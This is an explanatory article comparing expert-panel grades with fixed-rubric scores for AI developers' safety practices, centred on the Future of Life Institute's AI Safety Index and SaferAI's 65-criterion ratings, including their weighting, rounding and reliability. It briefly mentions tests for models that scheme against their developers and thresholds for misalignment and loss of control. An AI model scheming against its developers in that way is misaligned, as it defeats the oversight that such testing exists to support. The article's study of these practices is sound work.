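# Expert panels and fixed rubrics for grading the safety of AI developers

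## What it means to grade an AI developer's safety

A safety grade for an AI developer is a published judgment of how well the company manages the dangers of the advanced AI it builds. One widely reported set comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies. None scored higher than a C+. Anthropic came first, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

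SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, checks each company's written safety policy against 65 criteria and adds up the points. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for twelve companies, from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere.

### What graders look at, and who reads the result

These grades assess companies, while some other indexes grade the models themselves. Artificial Analysis, in *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A developer grade covers things that nobody can learn by using a chatbot, such as whether the company tests for dangerous abilities before release and lets outsiders test too, who inside the company can stop a launch, and whether employees can report a danger without losing their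 jobs. The business technology outlet eWeek, in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, told readers to treat the index as a benchmark of how vendors govern themselves and not as a ranking of products. The distinction is not entirely strict, since the Future of Life Institute also includes models' results on public safety tests in its grades.

Much of the evidence comes from safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they identify, measure and limit severe risks from their AI models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Frameworks began as voluntary statements but now have some legal weight. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California requires large developers to publish one and can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

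Academics grade developers as well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 companies against their promises to the US government. One person, Zach Stein-Perlman, produces AI Lab Watch, a website that scores developers on a broad range of safety practices.

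The readers are a mixed group. Stelling and colleagues have in mind regulators, investors, civil society groups and the firms that build on other companies' models and may inherit their liabilities. The Future of Life Institute wants to put reputational pressure on developers and to help policymakers and the public tell real safety measures from empty commitments. Journalists carry the letters to everyone else. The companies themselves read the grades too, at least according to Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, who told the news outlet Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute's survey of developers was already affecting their internal discussions. (He is hardly a neutral witness on this.)

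A regulator checking whether a company kept a particular promise needs the score on that promise and the text that score is based on, while a newspaper reader probably wants a single letter grade.

### One paragraph, two methods

Suppose a company's safety framework contains this invented paragraph:

> We will not release a model that could give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon. Our safety team tests every new model for this ability before release. If a model shows it, we may delay release until we have suitable safeguards, taking into account what other developers have done.

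A panel grade is one that experts give after weighing a body of evidence as a whole, without fixed weights for its parts. Suppose two experts read the paragraph. One focuses on the last sentence. She thinks the opening line means little because the company has promised nothing if a competitor has already gone ahead, and she gives a D+. Her colleague thinks that naming a specific harm and testing every model for it is a decent start, and he gives a C+. On the US grade-point scale, these grades are 1.3 and 2.3, and their average of 1.8 rounds to a C-.

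A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute made a complaint like the first expert's, objecting that OpenAI's framework "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors".

A fixed rubric is a published list of criteria with scoring levels and a set rule for adding the scores up. Here is a tiny one, with a point for each item:

1. The framework states the greatest risk the company will accept in each area it covers. A described scenario is enough.
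2. The company commits to testing every model before release.
3. The company commits to holding back any model that exceeds the limit until it has safeguards.

The first item is a simplified version of one of SaferAI's criteria. Its second sentence is an anchor, a written description of what earns a given score. The paragraph gets the first point for its scenario about the untrained person and the second for the testing it describes. It misses the third because "may delay" does not commit the company to anything, so it scores two out of three, or 67%.

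That score is more objective than the panel's C- in one respect, because anyone can see which item lost the point. But a stricter scorer could say that "serious help" is too vague to count as a limit, which would lower the score to 33%. Or the rubric's designer could decide that the third item matters most and count it double, which would lower the original score to 50%. The list also has no item about competitors, so a scorer who shares the first expert's worry can't reflect it in the score.

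The two methods can also be compared on real frameworks. The institute used SaferAI's headings for the frameworks section of its index, but its panel assigned the grades. Both groups graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and ranked them in the same order except that Meta and Google DeepMind swapped places. The similarity is encouraging but weak evidence, because Anthropic replaced its framework between the two assessments.

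The main graders compare as follows.

| Grader | Who scores | Items | Scale | What the grader publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | Seven outside experts | 37 indicators, graded as six domains | Letters, A+ (4.3) to F (0) | Average grades, the evidence and selected comments; individual grades stay confidential |
| Stelling and colleagues, SaferAI ratings | SaferAI researchers, with colleagues reviewing | 65 weighted criteria | 0–100%, in seven levels | Every score, with quotations, reasons and suggested improvements |
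| Wan and colleagues, Foundation Model Transparency Index | The index's research team | 100 indicators | 0–100 points | Scores, indicators and transparency reports on the companies |
| Wang and colleagues, White House commitments | Two of the study's authors, then the whole team where they disagree | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 0–100% | Every final score, with a justification and sources |
| Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman | A broad range of company practices | 0–100% | Company scores and a tracker of safety research |

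### Where judgment enters

Expert panels and fixed rubrics both depend on judgment, though people sometimes describe panels as opinion and rubrics as measurement. Both involve judgment at five steps: choosing indicators, gathering evidence, scoring items, weighting them and setting grade boundaries. The methods differ mainly in who makes the judgments and when.

An indicator is one item on which a grader collects evidence about a company, such as whether it runs a bug bounty (a reward for outsiders who report flaws). Choosing indicators requires a view of what safety is. One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer could take safety seriously and still think that statement misguided. SaferAI took its criteria from risk management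 in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, as a deliberately demanding benchmark. Wang and colleagues had the least freedom in choosing indicators because they copied theirs word for word from the White House commitments, but they still had to decide what "protect children" requires of a software company.

Graders also use different evidence. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had disclosed about themselves. The institute adds press reports and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. SaferAI's researchers read only the frameworks, because they consider this fairer to companies that publish little. The choice of evidence can reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, whereas others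 also count things like research output. That explanation seems right, so which of the two companies is rated safer depends partly on what evidence the grader considers.

A rubric helps most with scoring, but scorers still have to use judgment. SaferAI's scale gives 25% to a criterion that a framework "partially" addresses and 50% to one that it "moderately" addresses, and Stelling and colleagues admit that the distinction is not always clear. Yes-or-no items are clearer, but the two scorers in the White House study still initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 scores. A panelist has a bigger task, because she must turn all the evidence in a domain into a single letter grade.

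Panels and rubrics differ most in how they set weights. A panel leaves both scoring and weighting to each grader, so two experts can agree on every fact about a company and still grade it differently. A rubric fixes the weights before anyone scores a company. This stops a scorer from shifting the emphasis to favor a company she likes, but the weights may still be wrong. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, which puts Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI. That lead comes from risk governance, where Anthropic scores 49% and OpenAI 35%. Without that dimension, OpenAI would lead 33% to 29%.

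In the AI Safety Index, panelists choose their own weights within each domain, but the institute then averages the six domains by a fixed rule that weights them equally. Existential safety, with four indicators, therefore counts as much as information sharing, with ten.

Finally, someone has to decide how to convert average scores into letter grades. The institute's scorecard is consistent with a rule that a company earns a letter only if its average reaches that letter's value. B- begins at 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+. Rounding to the nearest letter would be just as defensible, and it would raise the grades of six of the nine companies, give Anthropic a B- and cut the number of failing grades from three to one. The institute printed two different grades for OpenAI's 2.28, a C on the scorecard and a C+ in the accompanying text.

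SaferAI gives percentages instead of letter grades, so readers must decide for themselves how bad a score such as 34% is. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51%. A pass mark of 50% would therefore require nearly all the best practice that the industry has so far put on paper.

### Reliability and validity

Every part of grading involves judgment, so it is useful to know whether the grades deserve trust. Two ideas from measurement theory help answer that.

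A grade is reliable if it comes out much the same when a different person gives it or when someone repeats the method. The most important form of reliability here is inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different graders give the same company the same grade on the same evidence. Validity is the extent to which a grade measures what it claims to measure, in this case the safety of a company's practice.

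A grade can easily be reliable without being valid. In the White House study, Wang and colleagues gave 14 of the 16 companies full marks on the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. Many of these companies received full marks because they make no audio or image models. Scorers who accept that convention will agree on these points every time, but the points don't measure how careful the companies are. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Scorers can easily apply this rule consistently too, but the point may not track the safety of children.

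If seven experts give a company grades ranging from D to B, and their errors fall evenly on both sides of the grade it deserves, the average may be close to right even though no single grade is reliable. This is the best argument for using a panel. It fails if the experts share a bias, because averaging only cancels errors in opposite directions.

A score's validity also depends on how the reader uses it. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the transparency index, the highest score in the index's history, while Anthropic was in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues set out to measure disclosure, and the scores may be valid for that purpose, but an investor would be wrong to read them as a safety ranking.

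### Five tests for the two methods

The comparison between panels and rubrics uses five tests. Agreement and repeatability concern reliability, openness lets an outsider check a grade, and the other two mostly concern validity.

1. Agreement between graders. Do different people, looking at the same evidence about the same company, reach the same grade?
2. Repeatability. Could another team follow the published method and get the same result, and can readers compare one edition with the next? The average score on the transparency index fell by 17 points in 2025, but its team had also made several indicators harder to satisfy that year, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. The drop therefore mixes worse disclosure with a stiffer exam.
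3. Openness of reasoning. Does the grader publish a rationale, meaning the written reasons and evidence in support of each score, in enough detail for a reader to disagree with a particular step?
4. The ability to see past good paperwork. A company can write an excellent policy and ignore it, or do careful work and publish little. Stelling and colleagues concede that their criteria register whether a framework contains a commitment, and not whether the commitment is any good.
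5. Resistance to graders' existing opinions of particular companies. Axios pointed out that several members of the institute's panel have significant concerns about advanced AI, and the Future of Life Institute accepts that panelists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". General pessimism of that kind may lower every company's grade about equally. A grader who thinks well or badly of one company in particular can change the ranking, and a rubric gives her less room to do it, though she still has to decide what counts as "partially addressed".

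## How an expert panel arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the most detailed public example of a panel grade. The fourth edition, from July 2026, is the newest on the institute's home page. For each edition, the institute's staff choose the companies and indicators, collect the evidence and send it to outside experts. The experts use it to grade the companies, and the staff average the grades. What the experts know about a company therefore depends heavily on what the staff found.

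### Choosing companies and indicators

The Future of Life Institute started its selection of companies from the 11 April 2026 standings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It wanted companies that had released the most capable models and were still investing in new ones, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, a French company, joined the list for the first time. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition, as it had done for Meta in the previous edition.

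Mistral, which came last, said that the index does not suit its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. That might excuse a low mark on preventing users from removing safeguards, but Mistral could still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and it has published neither.

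The 37 indicators fall into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether independent experts test a model before release | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | How the company responds to serious incidents | B- | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether the framework sets measurable risk thresholds | B- | C+ |
| Existential safety | 4 | Whether the company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ | D+ |
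| Governance and accountability | 4 | How good the whistleblowing policy is | B | C |
| Information sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models | B+ | B- |

In the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute set out its criteria for choosing indicators. An indicator should, for example, reveal real differences between companies and favor what a company has done over what it has promised. There must also be enough public evidence to judge it. This last criterion is practical, but it leaves gaps in what the index grades, such as how well a company protects its model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, which companies rarely disclose.

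### Gathering the evidence

The staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026. Most of it came from the companies' own documents, and the rest included benchmark results and press reports. On 20 April they emailed each company a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. New questions covered whether a company's outside testers depend on it for money or have a role in its governance.

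Ignoring the survey can lower a company's grades, because answering it is one of the ten information-sharing indicators and because the panel has less evidence on everything the survey covers. xAI may be an example. In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute noted that xAI had no public whistleblowing policy but had described its internal one in the survey, and the panel gave the company a D for governance. In 2026 xAI didn't answer, and its governance grade fell to an F. Meta ignored the survey in both 2025 editions but answered it in 2026, and its grade rose from D to D+ for governance and from D- to D+ for information sharing. Other things changed at both companies, so the survey can't explain all of the movement in their grades, but some of it probably reflects what the companies told the institute rather than what they did.

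The staff arranged the evidence in grading sheets, which run to 85 pages. Each sheet defines one indicator, explains why it matters and sets out the facts company by company. The level of detail can vary widely between companies, as in the sheet on dangerous capability tests. Under biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's entry gives the company's conclusion about its model Claude Opus 4.7, the reasons for it and five kinds of test, including sessions in which eleven specialists probed the model. xAI's entry lists the abilities the company tested but notes that the company assigned the model no risk level. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral contain only the words "Not Mentioned".

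An empty entry may mean that a company ran no tests or that it ran some but didn't disclose them. The institute admits that it often can't tell which, and it lets each expert decide how to interpret the missing information. When grading governance at the companies with the least evidence, some panelists found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers.

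The sheets also quote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and state laws from California, New York and Illinois, and summarise Chinese regulation. The institute tells panelists to treat this legal material as background, not as a rubric. One reason to do so is that a law sets a minimum, so a panel that graded compliance would give full marks to a company that did only what the law required. The law also has gaps. The institute notes that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly call for companies to have a strategy against existential risk, which is one of the index's six domains.

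In July 2025 the institute conceded that its method was "rather Western-centric", because it rewarded voluntary policies and disclosure, which are less common where the state already regulates AI. It added the Chinese summary in the next edition so that panelists could judge Chinese companies in their own setting. This helps with fairness but makes the grades harder to interpret, since, according to the institute, the 2026 ratings of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

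### What the panelists decide

The institute says it chose its seven panelists for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They include machine learning professors and governance specialists, and they have their own views about AI. They received the sheets and survey answers on 3 June. Each panelist then gave every company a single letter grade for each domain she assessed, but didn't have to mark the separate indicators.

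Panelists grade only the domains in their own field. A researcher who studies how to make models reliable may know little about whistleblowing law, and her guess would add noise to the average. But because different groups grade different domains, a gap between two domains' grades may partly reflect differences between the graders. The institute reports that existential safety is the industry's weakest domain, which may well be true, but stricter graders could also have lowered its grades. Comparisons between companies within one domain are more reliable, as long as the same people graded all of them.

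The case for letting panelists choose their own weights within a domain is that the importance of one fact can depend on another. For example, Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy, but panelists noted that the company enforces an agreement that stops people from criticising it. A fixed formula would add points for the policy and subtract some for the agreement, whereas a panelist can conclude that the agreement makes the policy nearly worthless. Panelists can also respond to things the index's designers didn't foresee, which matters in an industry that changes this fast.

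Panelists grade each company against an absolute standard rather than against its rivals. If they graded on a curve, the best company would get an A even if the whole industry were careless. On an absolute scale every company can do badly, and six of the nine received an F for existential safety. An absolute scale should also make editions comparable, but only if the panelists' idea of a C stays the same from year to year.

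Finally, panelists may explain their grades but don't have to. This shortens the job, which probably helps the institute recruit busy people. But the published comments come only from panelists who chose to write them, so a reader can't tell whether the others agreed. In the risk assessment domain, two panelists singled out OpenAI for covering the widest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests for models that scheme against their developers. Both companies got a C+. The institute puts OpenAI narrowly ahead, but the comments don't show how the rest of the panel weighed breadth against depth.

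### The arithmetic

The institute averages the panelists' grades for each domain and then averages the six domain scores. Repeating the second step from the letter grades does not reproduce any company's published score. Anthropic's six letters, for example, convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66.

| Company | Mean of its six domain letters | Published score | Gap |
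|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | 0.11 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | 0.06 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | 0.27 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The likely explanation is that the institute rounds domain scores down to letters, as it seems to do with overall scores, but averages the exact numbers. A domain score of 2.68 would then be shown as a C+, and anyone who converted that letter back to a number would get 2.3, losing 0.38. The institute doesn't state this rule, only that it uses the US grade-point system for "grade boundaries", so rounding down is a well-supported inference.

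If the institute rounded scores to the nearest letter, some letters would overstate the score and others would understate it. The gaps in the table would probably be a mix of positive and negative, but all nine are positive. Meta's score alone rules out nearest rounding. Its letters are three D+s, a C-, a D- and an F, and the highest average that could produce them under nearest rounding is 1.26, but Meta scored 1.32.

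For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute published domain scores to two decimal places, which allows a direct check of the grading. All 48 domain letter grades are consistent with rounding down. For example, Google DeepMind's 2.68 for risk assessment appeared as a C+. Rounding to the nearest letter would have raised at least 21 of the 48 grades by one step. Each company's overall score also matches the average of its exact domain scores to within a hundredth of a point.

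The stray C+ for OpenAI in the text of the 2026 edition is probably a mistake. The previous edition uses the same wording and correctly gives OpenAI a C+ for a score of 2.31, so somebody may have updated the number but not the letter. Axios reported OpenAI's grade as a C.

Rounding down makes the index look slightly harsher than its scores. The effect is largest at the bottom, where an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7, about twice the width of any other grade. xAI's 0.65 and Mistral's 0.33 therefore both get an F, although xAI's score is almost double Mistral's. The letters can also mislead readers about how companies rank. Alibaba Cloud's domain letters are better on average than Z.ai's, but Z.ai ranks higher by a hundredth of a point.

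OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026 because its score fell by 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it kept its C. If three experts graded a domain, one of them could have kept OpenAI at a C+ by giving it a B- there instead of a C. That would add 0.7 to one of three grades in one of six domains, or about 0.04 to the overall score.

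OpenAI's total changed little because larger changes in its domain scores nearly cancelled out. If the rounding rule is right, its scores for risk assessment and governance each fell by more than 0.2, while its scores for current harms and existential safety each rose by at least 0.2. The domain grades therefore show what changed at OpenAI better than the overall grade does.

### How the index has changed

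The first edition of the index appeared in December 2024. Seven experts graded six companies in six domains, according to the index's page on the Future of Life Institute website. The institute has since changed nearly everything except the number of domains.

| Edition | Experts | Companies | Indicators | Companies answering the survey | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
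| July 2025 | 6 | 7 | 33 | 3 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 8 | 35 | 5 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| July 2026 | 7 | 9 | 37 | 5 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

The new companies were DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud that December and Mistral in 2026. The panel also changed each time. Before the second edition, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio left because he had too many other commitments, Atoosa Kasirzadeh paused her work for family reasons, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined. Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined for the third edition. Robert Trager joined for the fourth, and Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman were no longer on the panel. Only David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on all of the last three panels. Replacing a generous grader with a stricter one lowers scores even if no company has changed its practices.

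The indicators have changed less, and usually for a good reason. In December 2025 the institute dropped two tests of how well models resist attack because nobody could repeat them on newer models. It adopted a set of ongoing benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and added three indicators on whether companies had signed up to particular codes and statements. In 2026 it added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on serious incidents and one on military use.

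Even a seemingly harmless change, such as moving an indicator to another domain, can shift the weights. In July 2025, lobbying was one of five governance indicators. The institute then renamed it and moved it to information sharing, where it is one of ten. If panelists weight the indicators in a domain about equally, the move halved lobbying's weight in the overall grade, from a thirtieth to a sixtieth.

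The institute says it keeps the indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time. Comparisons are most reliable for large changes in score and for companies that weren't particularly affected by changes to the assessment. DeepSeek's score, which rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in the second half of 2025 and then fell to 0.47, is harder to interpret. The rise coincided with the new summary of Chinese law, new indicators and two new panelists, and nobody outside the institute can say how much each contributed. Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D- in 2026. One panelist cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, which is the sort of evidence that the new incidents indicator brings in, so part of the fall may be due to a broader test rather than worse conduct.

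### What the method costs

A panel depends on people with little spare time. The 2026 sheets contain 333 entries, one for each company on each indicator, and a panelist who graded every domain would have to use them to assign 54 letter grades. In late 2025 the panel had ten days for a slightly smaller job. Bengio's departure shows that some of the most qualified people can't keep serving. A short deadline also encourages graders to rely on what they already know about a company, especially when they don't have to write down their reasons.

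The second drawback is uneven coverage. The institute doesn't publish how many experts graded each domain, though it required at least three for the December 2025 edition. All eight scores for current harms in that edition match an average of three letter values (Anthropic's 2.43, for example, is 7.3 divided by 3), so very probably only three of the eight experts graded that domain. The scores for existential safety fit six graders and no other number from three to eight. If this is right, each expert grading current harms had twice as much influence on a company's overall score as each expert grading existential safety, because the institute weights the two domains equally. An unusually strict or generous grader also distorts the average more in a group of three than in a group of six.

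The third drawback is that nobody outside the panel can see how each panelist weights the indicators. Suppose two panelists agree that Meta deserves a B for both indicators on its whistleblowing policy, a D for its corporate structure and an F for how it has treated critics. The first counts all four equally, gets 1.75 and gives a C-. The second thinks the treatment of critics should count for half, gets 1.17 and gives a D. Their average is a D+, which is also Meta's real grade for governance. But two panelists who disagreed about the facts could produce the same D+, and Meta would need to know which had happened before it could respond sensibly.

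The new indicator on military use raises the same problem in practice. It covers all nine companies, and the grading sheets describe defense work at most of them. Yet the institute reports that panelists explicitly weighed this evidence only for Anthropic, whose work for the Pentagon they criticised. They may have given it no weight for the other companies, or they may have marked those companies down too without saying so. Anthropic still got the highest grade in the domain, a B-, and a reader can't tell whether it would have got a B without the Pentagon work.

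## How a fixed rubric arrives at a score

SaferAI decides how much each item counts before it scores any company, and it publishes the weights. Companies and readers can therefore trace a total back to individual items and recalculate it. The scorers still make more choices than a reader might guess from the final percentage.

### From risk management to 65 criteria

SaferAI published a framework for managing AI risk, modeled on practice in older industries, and then turned it into a rating system. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes the early version, in which ratings went up to 5. A rating above 4 meant strong risk management, and every company fell far short of that.

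The first ratings, from October 2024, drew on everything the companies had published, including research papers. Stelling and colleagues later narrowed the evidence to safety frameworks, partly because a paper may describe something a company did only once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers nobody listed in advance. If Anthropic's framework doesn't mention the practice, a scorer can't tell whether the company still uses it.

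The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, and each dimension makes up a quarter of the total.

| Dimension | Criteria | Average weight of one criterion | Example of a criterion | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 9 | 2.8% | Whether the company looks for risks that nobody has listed yet | OpenAI, 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 15 | 1.7% | Whether it states the most risk it will accept | OpenAI, 28% |
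| Risk treatment | 21 | 1.2% | Whether it defines the security measures that protect its models | Anthropic, 41% |
| Risk governance | 20 | 1.3% | Whether an executive is responsible for risk | Anthropic, 49% |

The rubric weights its dimensions equally, so a criterion tends to count for more in a dimension that has few of them. Risk identification has fewer than half as many criteria as governance. The researchers also set weights within each dimension according to their own view of what matters. Multiplying the weights together gives each criterion's share of the total score. The two largest shares, 5% each, are for how well the framework covers the known risks and how well it justifies leaving any out. A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short counts for 3.25%.

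A commitment not to interfere with the findings of safety evaluations has the lowest weight of any criterion, 0.19%. All twelve companies scored zero on it, and making the commitment in full would add less than a fifth of a point to a company's score. That weight seems low for something that affects how far outsiders can trust the rest of a company's evidence.

### Levels and scorers

Each criterion gets one of seven scores: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, and one that barely acknowledges it gets 10%. The steps are smaller at the ends because Stelling and colleagues think distinguishing silence from a passing mention takes more precision than distinguishing between two middling answers.

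A small disagreement in the middle of the scale moves a score by 25 points. On one of the most heavily weighted criteria, that changes the total by 1.25 points, which is more than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. If the scorers had given OpenAI 75% instead of 50% for explaining which risks it leaves out, OpenAI would have come first.

Only one of the 780 scores is 100%. Anthropic received it for stating how often it will test its models, in terms of both elapsed time and computing power. Naver, a South Korean company, received 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

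The scorers read only policies, so they can judge only how thoroughly a framework describes a practice. Several of the anchors refer to "implementation", which therefore has to mean something closer to "description", although Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described 100% as meaning that a company had put its measures into practice in exemplary fashion.

One researcher scored the criteria on risk identification, analysis and treatment, and a second scored those on governance. Two more then reviewed every score to check that the reasons were sound and that the scorers had judged companies consistently. The team revised the scores until few disagreements remained, and rescored the affected criteria when a company updated its framework during the assessment.

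Because the same person scored all twelve companies on a given criterion, a strict scorer would lower everyone's marks on it but probably not change the ranking. Comparisons between dimensions are less reliable. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 75% for governance and 39% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance precedents from other industries, while risk analysis for AI is still being worked out. This is plausible, but a more generous scorer for governance would produce a similar gap.

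The published reasons and suggested improvements total more than 100,000 words, or about 130 words per score, whereas the Future of Life Institute doesn't require its panelists to write any reasons or suggestions.

One person can apply a rubric, as Stein-Perlman does for AI Lab Watch. A single scorer applies one standard throughout, which helps when comparing companies, but he has no colleague to catch a missed paragraph or an unfair reading. His evidence has still been useful to Stelling and colleagues, who cite AI Lab Watch when they point out that xAI's draft framework contained specific limits on dangerous abilities, that its model Grok 4 exceeded the limits on cyberattack skills, and that the final framework dropped them.

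### One criterion from start to finish

Criterion 2.1.1.1 is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. The company's framework must state this tolerance clearly for each area of risk it covers. The tolerance can be a number, such as deaths from biological weapons or economic damage from cyberattacks, but a described scenario is enough.

Meta's framework lists catastrophic outcomes that the company says it must strive to prevent. One is "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long-form fraud and scams". This wording sets no threshold for "widespread", but a reader can picture what Meta wants to prevent, and the framework lists similarly concrete outcomes for each area. Meta scored 75%, the highest on this criterion.

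Google DeepMind got 10%. Its framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and says that they correspond to "heightened risk of severe harm", but doesn't define either term. It also sets no limit for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, because its thresholds there are only exploratory.

These scores then pass through four rounds of averaging.

| Level of the rubric | Share of the level above | Meta | Google DeepMind |
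|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance defined in words | 33% | 75% | 10% |
| Tolerance defined | 80% | 28% | 3% |
| Setting a risk tolerance | 35% | 22% | 4% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 25% | 27% | 21% |
| Total | | 21% | 20% |

The first round averages the criterion with two others that require numbers. One requires a probability for each scenario, and the other requires figures for both severity and probability. Meta scored 10% and 0% on these, and Google DeepMind scored 0% on both, so Meta's average falls to 28% and Google DeepMind's to 3%. A company that described its limits perfectly in words but gave no numbers could earn only a third of the marks for defining its tolerance. Whether that is fair depends on whether anyone can yet credibly estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

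The next round adds a small component for how the company chose its limits, such as whether it consulted the public or regulators. Meta scored 0% and Google DeepMind 5%. The third round adds the largest component, which covers how the company turns its limits into measurable warning signs and matching safeguards. The two companies score nearly the same on it, 29% and 30%, so Meta's advantage shrinks. The last round averages the four dimensions.

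The criterion makes up 2.3% of the total score (33% × 80% × 35% × 25%). Meta's 75% on it therefore adds 1.7 points to its total, and Google DeepMind's 10% adds 0.2. That difference of 1.5 points is about twice Meta's overall lead over Google DeepMind, which is about 0.75 points before rounding. If Google DeepMind had scored 50% on the criterion, as OpenAI and xAI did, it would have finished ahead of Meta.

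An older set of scores shows how much a criterion's wording can matter. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, a table from July 2025, includes the same criterion with the same weight, but specifies a tolerance for "most" risks where the later version says "all". Meta and xAI both scored 90% on the older wording. Meta later fell to 75% and xAI to 50%, while the scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't change. xAI's framework had also changed, and the final version sets no limit for loss of control. Meta's lower score may reflect the stricter wording alone. Stelling and colleagues say that they keep their method fixed over time, but a 15-point drop is not good evidence about a company's conduct if one changed word in the criterion could explain it.

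Some of the published arithmetic is wrong. NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere each scored 10% or less on all three criteria about warning signs, so their average for the group can't exceed 10%, yet each has a group score of 15%. Correcting this would lower each company's overall score by about half a percentage point. Stelling and colleagues also give three different values for the best score a company could reach on risk analysis by copying its peers. The value is 30% in the text, 39% in one table and 28% in another. The 39% follows from the scores on the separate criteria, while the 28% is OpenAI's score. The best achievable total is 54% if the 39% is used and 51% if the 28% is used. By the study's own definition, 54% is correct.

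### Yes-or-no items

Wang and colleagues divided eight White House commitments into 30 indicators and scored each indicator yes or no. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, each of the 100 indicators is worth one point.

The advantage of a yes-or-no item is that two people can usually settle it by looking. If one scorer finds no bug bounty and her colleague does, he can show her the page. With a graded criterion, they might agree on everything a framework says and still disagree about whether it deserves 25% or 50%, and no further fact would settle the matter. (Vague wording can still cause trouble for a yes-or-no item, as the White House study found.)

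The disadvantage of a yes-or-no item is that someone has to choose the threshold for a pass. Suppose SaferAI turned its criterion on risk tolerance into a yes-or-no item. If a pass required what now earns 25%, eight of the twelve companies would pass. At 50%, only OpenAI, Meta and xAI would pass, and at 75%, only Meta would. At any threshold, a company just below it would get the same score as one that never mentioned the subject.

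Repeating the exercise with all 65 criteria changes the ranking. The next table shows how many criteria each company would pass at a threshold of 50% or 75%, with every criterion weighted equally.

| Company | SaferAI's published score | Criteria at 50% or more | Criteria at 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29 | 11 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 23 | 11 |
| Meta | 21% | 13 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 14 | 2 |

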